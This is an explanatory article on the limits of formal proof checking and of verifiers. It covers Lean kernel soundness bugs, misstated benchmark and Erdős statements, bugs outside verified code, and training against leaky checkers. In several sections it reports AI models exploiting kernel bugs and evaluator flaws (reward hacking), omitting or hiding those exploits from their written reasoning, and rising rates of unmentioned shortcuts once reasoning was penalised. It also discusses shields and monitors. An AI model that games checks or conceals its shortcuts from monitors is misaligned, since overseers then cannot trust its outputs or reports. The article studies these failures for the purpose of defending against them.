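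De Moura expects more cases like this. Brossard quotes him as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." De Moura proposes having several kernels written by different people. Lean (2026) argued in slides from June that a disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The Collatz proof is an example, according to the postmortem, because it needed two different bugs in two programs and wouldn't have passed an up-to-date nanoda.

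The bug with undetermined propositions is evidence against relying on this too heavily, because one false proof passed both the official kernel and nanoda, a separate implementation. Lean4lean is apparently unaffected, even though it is less independent of the official kernel than nanoda is. Lean Kernel Arena describes it as derived directly from the official kernel and likely to share some of its bugs, and it did share one in the Collatz case. Running all three checkers would probably have caught both false proofs, but nobody could have known in advance which checker would reject each one.

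Lawrence Paulson, a co-creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He acknowledged that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. But Isabelle's kernel does much less. It follows a 1970s design called LCF. As *50 years of proof assistants* explains, only the kernel of such a system can create an object of type "theorem", and only by applying rules of inference to axioms or existing theorems. Code outside the kernel builds inductive types out of those basic rules. If that code makes a mistake, the construction fails without producing a false theorem.

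Lean's kernel handles inductive types itself, and at least four of August's 12 kernel changes concerned them, including the fix for the Collatz bug. A smaller kernel would have kept that code out of the trusted base. It wouldn't have helped against every bug, since any kernel has to compare expressions and run on some memory system.

An LCF-style system doesn't need to keep a proof once it has the theorem. This saves memory, but a second checker can't check the proof unless the system records it anyway. Lean keeps complete proof terms, so other people can write checkers for them. Lean and Rocq also evaluate functions inside the kernel, which can replace many small proof steps with one calculation.

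Kumar's company takes another approach by using a formally verified checker, Candle, which he co-authored. There is a machine-checked proof that Candle does what it should.

### How many checkers agree

Lean's developers run the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof-checking kernels. Anyone can submit a checker, and the arena runs it on exported proofs. In late November 2026 it had 36 checkers, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and assembly. The tests included 150 valid proofs and 97 invalid ones.

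Eleven checkers, including the official kernel, got all 247 right. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof. One of the nine, *vow-lean-kernel*, was written entirely by Claude Code and accepted two. The remaining checkers sometimes rejected valid proofs or declined to answer, but those failures can't let a false theorem through.

A perfect score is limited evidence that a checker will reject new invalid proofs, because some of the tests are old exploits that developers have already dealt with. For example, *nat-rec-rules* uses an invalid proof that nanoda accepted until its developers fixed the error. Go programs have similarly beaten every old adversary and then lost to a new one. Some of the 36 checkers are also ports or variants of others, so their results aren't all independent.

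Still, a second check takes little time. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, is 112 million lines long when exported as text. The official kernel checks all of it in 34 minutes, and the fastest checker takes about one minute.

### Checking the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether smooth solutions always exist. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* contains the Lean proofs. They show that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. (Whether the Lean statement says the same thing as the original problem is a separate question that no kernel can answer.)

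OpenAI wrote the proof for a test release of Lean 4.34.0 and included instructions for checking it with comparator. Lean Kernel Arena has added a proof called "navier-stokes-euler", presumably the same one, judging by the name. The arena reports that the exported text takes up 1.5 GB and that version 4.35.0 of the official kernel accepted it in 11.2 minutes. That version includes all the fixes from July to September, so the proof can't depend on any of the bugs they fixed.

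Another 26 checkers, including nanoda, accepted the proof, and eight declined it, failed or ran out of time. Only lean4lean rejected it. The arena counts this as a mistake by lean4lean, which also rejects six other proofs that the arena counts as valid. It seems much more likely that lean4lean wrongly rejected a valid proof than that 27 checkers missed an error, even if many of them share code.

An even more independent check is to prove the result again in a different proof assistant, with a different logic and kernel. This was done for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain kind of polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced the three-dimensional counterexample, which he had found with Claude Fable, in July 2026, and Lean proofs appeared the same day. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian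 Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) then verified it in Isabelle. Several mathematicians also confirmed it independently, according to *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (Smithsonian Magazine, 2026). This counterexample is much easier to recheck than a proof that fills 1.5 GB, because the map is short and most of the work is algebra.

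## What if the proof is valid but the statement is wrong?

If the proof checker is sound, most of the remaining risk is that a person or model wrote the wrong formal statement, since the checker can't compare the statement with the intended question.

For the Navier–Stokes proof, the evidence on this point is fairly reassuring, because OpenAI, which needed the proof, didn't write the Lean statement. It came from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of more than 7,500 mathematical statements in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about the collection, OpenAI changed only details such as imports and notation, and the proof establishes two of the four alternatives in the official problem.

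### How a small slip changes a theorem

In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number, so 2 − 3 = 0. This can make a true statement false. For example, (a − b) + b = a holds for all integers, but with Lean's natural numbers (2 − 3) + 3 = 3. It can also make a false statement provable, such as the claim that x − 3 = 0 has more than one solution, because 0, 1, 2 and 3 all work.

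*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from FormalMath, a set of 5,560 problems. Let M be the set of numbers a² + 1 and N the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The right answer is that N contains everything in M and also 1. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction stops at 0, so b² − 4b comes out as 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3. The formula then gives 5 for all three, and N no longer contains 1 or 2. Since M still contains 2, the theorem is false and no prover can prove it.

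Contradictory hypotheses have the opposite effect. If a theorem assumes that n is both less than 3 and greater than 5, no number satisfies the assumptions, so Lean accepts a very short proof of any conclusion.

One problem in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, was misstated in Lean. It concerns an infinite word that repeats with shortest period N. The Lean version expressed "shortest" by assuming that no natural number below N is a period. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and shifting a word by zero places never changes it, so 0 qualifies as a period. The assumption can therefore never hold, and a prover could use this contradiction to finish the problem without considering words. The Lean version has since been corrected.

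The mistake can also be in a definition that the theorem uses. A contributor to Formal Conjectures defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one in which every coefficient is odd. Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above the polynomial's degree are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for such hazards. When a checker finds a subtraction that might go below zero, for example, it tries to prove that this can't happen in the statement, and issues a warning if the proof attempt fails. The researchers ran the checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 warnings. Of these, 398 came with a machine-checked certificate, such as a counterexample.

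| Benchmark | Versions audited | Problems, all versions | Warnings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The number of warnings divided by the number of problems is not an error rate. miniF2F has 488 problems, but the audit counts nearly all of them six or seven times because different groups maintain their own copies. One statement can also set off several checkers. Many warnings are harmless, because a denominator may be nonzero for a reason the checker didn't recognise. When a language model reviewed the warnings on ProverBench, it dismissed 35% of them without dismissing any confirmed errors.

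Even a certified finding doesn't always mean that a problem is misstated. In ProverBench, 199 of them concern declared axioms. If a benchmark file declares a theorem as an axiom, a prover can "prove" the theorem by citing it. That is a serious loophole, but the theorem itself may be stated correctly. The counts also leave out errors that the checkers can't detect, such as when half of a question is missing.

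The researchers sort the faults into three groups. Fidelity faults occur when the Lean statement doesn't match the intended problem. For example, a 1983 Olympiad problem asks solvers to prove an inequality and find when equality holds, but several versions of miniF2F contain only the inequality. Evaluation loopholes, such as the `apply?` bug in the previous section, let a prover score without a real proof. Maintenance faults include errors in the original source and changes in meaning as Lean's library develops.

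Specialists can misjudge these faults too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a linear algebra exercise as faulty because its Lean version omits the assumption that a vector space is finite-dimensional. The textbook makes that assumption, but the theorem is true without it, given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three usual axioms.

Faulty statements can lower a prover's score as well as raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified faults, all unprovable as written, and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, up from none for both. Something similar happened with one problem in PutnamBench, a set of 672 competition problems. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple program that keeps a language model working on a Lean proof. With GPT-5.5, the program solved all but two of the PutnamBench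 problems. After the benchmark's maintainers corrected one of those two, it solved that problem in seven of eight attempts.

A faulty statement can also raise scores, if it is weaker than the original problem and therefore easier to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested provers on a version of ProofNet in which other researchers had repaired such statements, and the provers did worse than on the original version. Errors that raise scores and errors that lower them can partly cancel out within one benchmark, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the statements are sound.

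### Proofs of the wrong problem

A misstated benchmark problem distorts a score, but a misstated open problem can lead people to believe that a famous question has been answered when it hasn't.

In November 2025, the prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a thread on a forum for Lean users, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked on how short the proof was and asked for somebody who knew the problem to check the statement. Within a few hours, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had proved the easier one, from two 1997 problem collections, and its proof seemed to have no bearing on the harder one in the original 1996 paper.

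Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalisation that went unnoticed until an AI found a trivial proof. Bloom puts less blame on whoever wrote the Lean statement, since it matched something Erdős had published. Bloom speculates that Erdős may have miswritten his own problem. The Lean version also contained an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

The published statement of Problem 728 was faulty. It asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a and b are each larger than some fixed fraction of n, and a + b exceeds n by more than a chosen multiple of log n. Because it sets no upper limit on a + b, anyone can take a = n and make b as large as they like, which makes both products equal to n!·b!. The corrected version keeps the excess between two multiples of log n. This rules out a = n when n is large, because b would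 then equal the excess, which is far smaller than the required fraction of n.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a proof from Aristotle that Kevin Barreto announced on 4 January 2026. The proof settled one reading of the problem, but it wasn't clear that Erdős had meant that reading. Forum participants worked out which version he had intended, and the next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument would extend to it. The problem now counts as fully solved.

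The count of solved problems can depend on how the statements are read. AlphaProof Nexus, a later Google DeepMind system, attempted all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements belong to seven problems, four of which were unambiguously resolved. Problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several meanings in number theory. The system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third.

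In these cases, people noticed the discrepancy by checking the source. Automated provers can also help, because an easy result on a supposedly hard problem is suspicious. Moalla and colleagues ran their program on 236 open targets from Formal Conjectures. It settled eight and also found short disproofs of several others, including the Poincaré conjecture. Mathematicians have known since the early 2000s that the Poincaré conjecture is true, so the formal statement had to be wrong, and it turned out to be missing a hypothesis.

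Google DeepMind has used its own provers in this way for some time. *Formal Conjectures* reports that contributors have fixed 291 misstatements. Of these, 252 were mistranslations of a clear source, 23 came from conventions the source left unstated, and 16 came from errors in the source itself.

This kind of search finds only some errors. The maintainers reviewed a random sample of 100 statements, mostly solved problems and simple tests, and found 14 that didn't match their sources. Four were unprovable as written, three were weaker than intended, and seven differed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the original problem. Attempts at a proof or disproof could expose the four unprovable statements and perhaps a couple of the weaker ones, but a proof of one of the other seven would look like an ordinary success.

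### What proofs about software leave out

For a program, the statement to prove is a specification of what the program must do. It can be wrong in all the ways described above, and it can also leave out part of the program.

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program for compressing and decompressing files, and proved in Lean that it works. One of the main theorems covers any data under a gigabyte: if lean-zip compresses the data and then decompresses the result, it recovers exactly the original. (Taken alone, this is a weak requirement, since a program that stored everything uncompressed would also meet it.)

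kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip in April 2026. The blog's author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know that the code was verified, and asked it to look for faults. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed software large numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. After some 105 million runs it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

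But it found two faults elsewhere. One was in the parser that reads the structure of a ZIP archive, a part of the program for which nobody had written theorems. The parser uses the file size given in the archive's header without checking it. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes makes the program request that much memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, on which every Lean program relies. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program may then write far more data than the reserved space can hold. A proof about lean-zip assumes the runtime is correct, so no theorem about the program's own code would have caught this. A fix was pending when the article appeared.

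A similar pattern appeared in two older studies. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like the program it was given. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and several ordinary compilers on randomly generated programs. They found many bugs in the stages of the ordinary compilers that optimise code, but none in the corresponding, verified stages of CompCert after about six years of processor time.

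Some of the bugs found in CompCert were in its front end, which the proof didn't cover at the time. Another came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that can't be encoded. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three verified systems that keep shared data consistent across several computers. The study found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that coordinate the computers, although protocol bugs are common in unverified systems. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that run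 the verification.

In all three cases, extensive testing suggests that the proofs removed the kind of bug they addressed. Most of the remaining bugs were in parts that the proofs left out or assumed to be correct. For a user, though, a crash in the parser is as bad as a crash in the decompressor. The tests also suggest that testers can concentrate on the code next to the verified part.

### When a model writes the specification

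Writing specifications by hand is slow, so language models increasingly do it. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which a model turns the user's request into a formal specification, writes a program, and proves that the program meets the specification. The proof doesn't cover the first step, so the specification may still misstate the request.

Models have become good at the last two steps, writing the program and proving that it meets the specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification. On an older type of Dafny task, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. All these figures take the specification as given,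 so they don't measure how often the programs did what someone wanted.

A specification can be incorrect, meaning it rejects some right programs, or incomplete, meaning it accepts some wrong ones. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list. The condition "the result is at least as large as every number in the list" is correct, because every right program meets it, but incomplete, because a program that returns the largest number plus one also meets it. Requiring the result to be in the list as well makes the specification complete. *Spec-Harness* (2026) measures correctness and completeness separately to show which one needs repair.

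Completeness appears to be the harder of the two. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) asked models to insert formal conditions into correct programs. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 89% of the conditions were valid code and 63% held when the correct program ran. Its completeness score, which measured how often the conditions caught deliberately introduced bugs, was only 26%. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones may do considerably better.

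Common ways of judging specifications can miss this weakness. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that most studies check only whether a given program satisfies the specification. A condition that is always true would pass this check. Errors in the specification also affect later stages. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) points out that they can change the difficulty of the programming task and even the task itself.

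Letting a model see the program while it writes the specification is riskier still. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement and a program that might or might not meet it. When the program was wrong, the models sometimes wrote a specification that was too weak or repeated the program's mistake, so the program passed verification. More elaborate prompting didn't fully prevent this. The formal specifications were also worse at predicting whether a program met its requirement than HoarePrompt, a method in which the model reasons about the program without formal proofs.

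A model-written specification adds a learned component at the one point that the proof checker can't inspect. Having a second model review the specification helps only partly. On 92 problems with known labels, Ammanamanchi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of mismatch between the original problem and its Lean version. It found 91% of the mismatches, but about three quarters of its alarms were false. It is therefore much more useful for choosing what a person should read than for making the final judgment.

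This is roughly how careful projects use models now. For their benchmark of 68 open conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom needed Lean versions of 18 that nobody had formalised. They generated these automatically, and Bloom then compared each with the original problem. People also review every contribution to Formal Conjectures, although contributors now write most of them with AI tools, which reviewers also use.

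One way to check a specification without having to judge it as a whole is to prove simple facts that should hold if its definitions are right. More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures are facts of this kind. Trying to prove that x + 1 has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition of odd coefficients.

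## What does a model learn when it is trained against its checker?

In the systems described so far, the wrapper doesn't change the model. If a test suite accepts a wrong program, the user gets that program, but the model is no more likely to write it again. Developers also use verifiers in training, where a wrong verdict does change the model.

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and its verdict becomes the reward. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works roughly as follows:

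1. The model writes a group of K answers to the same problem.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward r, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program calculates each answer's advantage, (r − r̄) / σ, where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the network's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.
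5. It repeats these steps on other problems, using the changed model.

The fourth step works the same way whether an answer passed because it was right or because the verifier made a mistake.

### How a rare false positive becomes common

Training reinforces a false positive most strongly when it is rare. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, show that if k of the K answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of

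√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk))

In a group of 16 answers, a lone pass has an advantage of 3.75. If eight answers pass, each has an advantage of 0.97. The larger advantage is useful when the lone pass is right, since a model can learn a lot from a rare success on a hard problem. But a false positive on a hard problem will often be the only pass, and then it gets the same advantage of 3.75.

Training also samples many answers. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, each step samples 16 answers to each of 16 problems. At that rate, an exploit that appears once in 9,000 answers, like the lone "{" that fools some judging models, would turn up about every 35 steps.

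Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers to a hard problem are correct, and 1% are wrong but pass the checker. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the odds of every passing answer relative to the failing ones.

| Rounds of training | Passes the verifier | Right | Wrong but passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 26.2% | 2.4% | 23.9% |
| 10 | 91.9% | 8.4% | 83.6% |
| 15 | 99.7% | 9.1% | 90.7% |

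With training, the model's rate of passing the checker becomes nearly perfect, but its share of right answers levels off at about 9%. Resampling has the same ceiling, but the trained model reaches it on its first try.

Real training can do worse because the model learns from the answers it writes, so the more common kind of passing answer gets more reinforcement and becomes even more common. The same exploit may also work on every problem, whereas a right answer usually works on only one.

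*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind, with a neural network that picks one response at a time. The verifier's acceptance rate and the share of exploits rose together, while correctness eventually fell. Nobody could have detected the decline from the training records, because the same records were compatible with several histories of correctness.

### A leaky evaluator and a strict one

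Detecting such a decline requires a second check that isn't used in training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard programming-contest problems, for 500 steps each. The reward came mostly from a "leaky" evaluator with three known flaws that let a program pass without solving the problem. The researchers also ran the same test cases through a strict evaluator without those flaws, which they used only for auditing.

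In the first set of runs, the prompt described the flaws. The leaky pass rate rose for all four models, while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Almost every program that passed was an exploit. Some versions of the prompt forbade exploiting the flaws, which delayed and somewhat reduced the rise but didn't prevent it.

In the second set, the prompt didn't mention the flaws, but the models had already trained on about 47,000 synthetic documents that mentioned them and called exploiting them misaligned. The leaky pass rate again rose above the strict one for all four models, and the known flaws explained most of the gap. The two Qwen models sometimes passed the strict evaluator, but mainly by storing the expected answers. The strict evaluator couldn't detect this because it used the same test cases, so even the audit overstated what those models had learned.

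Hu and colleagues also tried the documents and the reinforcement learning separately on two of the models. With either one alone, the models rarely passed even the leaky evaluator. So a model can train for 500 steps without exploiting a flaw in its evaluator if it never comes across that flaw. This is little reassurance about stronger models, which probably already know a good deal about test software.

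The reward required the models to write out some reasoning but didn't depend on its content, yet the reasoning often left out the exploit. In the second set of runs, a judging model classified about 30% of the Qwen models' exploits, and nearly all of Llama's and Gemma's, as hidden or disguised in the reasoning. A person who labelled 150 of the larger Qwen model's exploits put the share at 24%. Most of the reasoning that hid or disguised an exploit read like an ordinary attempt at the problem.

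The prompt also affected how often the larger Qwen model acknowledged its exploits in its reasoning. In the first set, it acknowledged 98% of them when the prompt included instructions to exploit, but only about 1% when the prompt included instructions not to.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

Developers can read a model's reasoning to catch shortcuts that the tests miss. *The Most Forbidden Technique* discusses an OpenAI paper in which models penalised for shortcuts found in their reasoning learned to hide their intent.

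Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, have since described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures.

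| Measure | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

The 61% measures how often certain terms appeared, not the number of shortcuts. The 36.4% in the last row is the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention, not a share of all tasks.

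If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked only the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown.

The same selection process as before would explain this. If two answers take the same shortcut and only one mentions it in the reasoning, that one is more likely to be penalised, so training favours the other.

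In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence, though from small-scale training, that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty also caused the 26% rise.

The figures also don't show whether the model meant to conceal anything. *Why do models task game* reports that when models misrepresent their work, their reasoning often shows no plan to deceive and may only mention that it is time to summarise the work. It is unclear how much of the misrepresentation is intent and how much is habit, but a monitor that relies on the reasoning misses the shortcut in both cases.

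The reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts at the end of the run, so reading it remained useful. Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep reasoning informative, because the models in Hu and colleagues' study left out exploits even though they weren't penalised for mentioning them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

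### When training against a checker works

Training against verifiers has also made models much more capable. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits it with driving the recent progress of reasoning models. AlphaProof learned to prove theorems this way, using Lean as its verifier. Lean is nearly exact, though there are loopholes around it, such as the `apply?` bug.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* also compares training on an exact verifier with training on deliberately degraded versions of it. One degraded version accepted too much, and in every replication the model trained on it earned a lower true reward than the model trained on the exact verifier. A second over-accepting verifier reduced true reward even more.

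A leak also does less harm when the model can find right answers more often. If the model in the earlier example had been right 20% of the time instead of 0.1%, the same training would have brought it to about 95%. Hu and colleagues used hard problems and fairly small models, so there were few right answers for training to reinforce instead of exploits.

A model trained against an exact verifier can still have a blind spot for situations that rarely come up in training. KataGo, for example, had one for rings of stones, which were too rare in its self-play.

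For many tasks, a strict check exists but is impractical to run on every answer. Li and colleagues tested whether strictly checking only some answers helps. They started with a 4-billion-parameter model that was already exploiting a weak test in 24% of its answers, and trained it for another 40 steps while strictly checking about a third of the answers that passed the weak test. When they checked the groups of answers with the fewest passes first, exploits fell to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they chose groups at random, 36% to 52% of the answers late in training were exploits.

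The groups with few passes matter most because their exploits get the largest advantages. But the model may learn nothing from a caught exploit if the training program scores it as an ordinary failure. Suppose four of 16 answers pass and all four are exploits. Scoring them as failures gives all 16 answers the same reward, so every advantage is zero. Li and colleagues instead set the reward for a caught exploit as far below a failure as a pass is above it. This reverses every advantage in the group, so training pushes the model away from the exploit. Without this penalty, choosing the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than choosing at random.

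The method assumes that the strict check is reliable. It would still reinforce an exploit that passes both checks, such as the stored answers in Hu and colleagues' study.

In 33 of 39 runs, Li and colleagues correctly predicted whether exploits would die out. They based each prediction on the advantages that exploits would receive, calculated from the run's starting point. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

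Some newer models exploit tests less than their predecessors did, as Gabor and colleagues found among Anthropic's reasoning models. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that this difference depends on the situation. They showed other models several programs that had passed the leaky evaluator, all written by their trained Qwen model for different tasks. The table shows how often each model then used one of the known exploits. The last column covers only tasks that the model failed on its first attempt, after which it had several more attempts with feedback.

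| Model | First attempt, 3 → 10 example programs | After a failed first attempt, 3 → 10 example programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% → 84.9% | 26.6% → 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% → 17.4% | 48.4% → 44.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% → 0.4% | 14.5% → 24.9% |

Opus 5 does much better than Opus 4.7 on first attempts but worse after a failure. Task selection may explain some of that reversal, because the last column leaves out every task that Opus 4.7 passed with an exploit on its first attempt. Selection can't explain GPT-5.5's results. GPT-5.5 almost never used an exploit on its first attempt, so a test that allowed only one attempt would have found almost nothing wrong with it.

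## Can an untrusted model be made safe by checking everything it does?

Several AI safety proposals assume that nobody can tell whether a powerful model is trustworthy. They call for checking its outputs before they affect the world, so that the model's intentions shouldn't matter.

The most ambitious proposal is Guaranteed Safe AI, set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It uses a world model to describe mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification to define which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the weather and other drivers, and the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules.

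The AI can remain a black box, but the guarantee holds only if the world model covers every effect that matters to the specification, the specification captures what people mean by harm, and the verifier is sound.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) makes a narrower proposal, in which a language model guesses a plan and external critics check it. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), each critic specialises in one aspect of the plan and gives feedback on it. If the critics are sound and cover every requirement, a plan that passes them all is correct according to their model of the task. A bad guess then only wastes time, as in AlphaProof. However, the language model also helps users complete their specifications and helps experts write the task models. If it introduces an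 error in either, the critics will check plans against the wrong requirements.

A shield monitors a controller as it runs and, if necessary, overrides its actions to keep it within a formal specification (*Follow the STARs*, 2025). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) shows how to generate shields automatically. In its experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones. These shields don't depend on how the learning algorithm works, but they need an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

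### A shield for the wrong road

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stopped lorry. A shield is designed on the assumption that the brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s². Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes v²/2a metres, which is 25 metres here. The shield leaves the controller in charge until the lorry is 25 metres away, then brakes fully. Ignoring delays, one can prove that the car never hits the lorry, whatever the controller does.

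On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the car hits the lorry at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 25), or about 14 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it assumes stronger braking than the wet road allows.

The designer can assume weaker brakes. The table shows what happens at 72 km/h under three assumptions about the brakes, and the top speed the shield would allow with only 25 metres of clear road.

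| Assumed deceleration | Braking starts | Dry road (8 m/s²) | Wet road (4 m/s²) | Icy road (1 m/s²) | Top speed with 25 m clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m away | Stops | Hits at 51 km/h | Hits at 67 km/h | 72 km/h |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m away | Stops | Stops | Hits at 62 km/h | 51 km/h |
| 1 m/s² | 200 m away | Stops | Stops | Stops | 25 km/h |

The last shield is safe on all three roads, but it makes the car crawl through traffic on a dry day.

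Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong, with a backup controller ready to take over. That would help here only if the monitor detected the wet road while the lorry was still at least 50 metres away. If the first sign is poor braking at 25 metres, the backup controller would take over too late.

The shield also needs the lorry's position, which in a self-driving car usually comes from a neural network. If the network doesn't recognise the lorry, the shield won't brake. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) makes the more general point that accurate predictions don't establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory or the execution of an action.

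According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. With an ε of one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety for that hour is about 96.5%. Raising it to 99.9% requires an ε of about one in 36 million.

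An error rate measured in ordinary driving may be far too low for this formula, because a controller trained to arrive quickly will tend to drive right up to the shield's limit, where an error about the brakes matters most. More generally, an AI that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find the ones that the world model wrongly rates as safe, which is another case of the optimiser's curse.

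### Is checking easier than producing?

All these proposals work only if checking is feasible for tasks that people can't do in a trusted way themselves. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives factoring as a clear example where it is. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, nobody else can in practice recover them from the product, but checking a proposed pair of primes takes a split second.

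In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that many tasks are easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A website like Instagram takes engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. People can also make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests. Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Ideally, people agree on what counts as success, and the check is fast, can run on many answers at once, closely tracks their quality and can rank them.

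Wei doesn't claim that checking is always easier. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Inventing a diet takes seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years.

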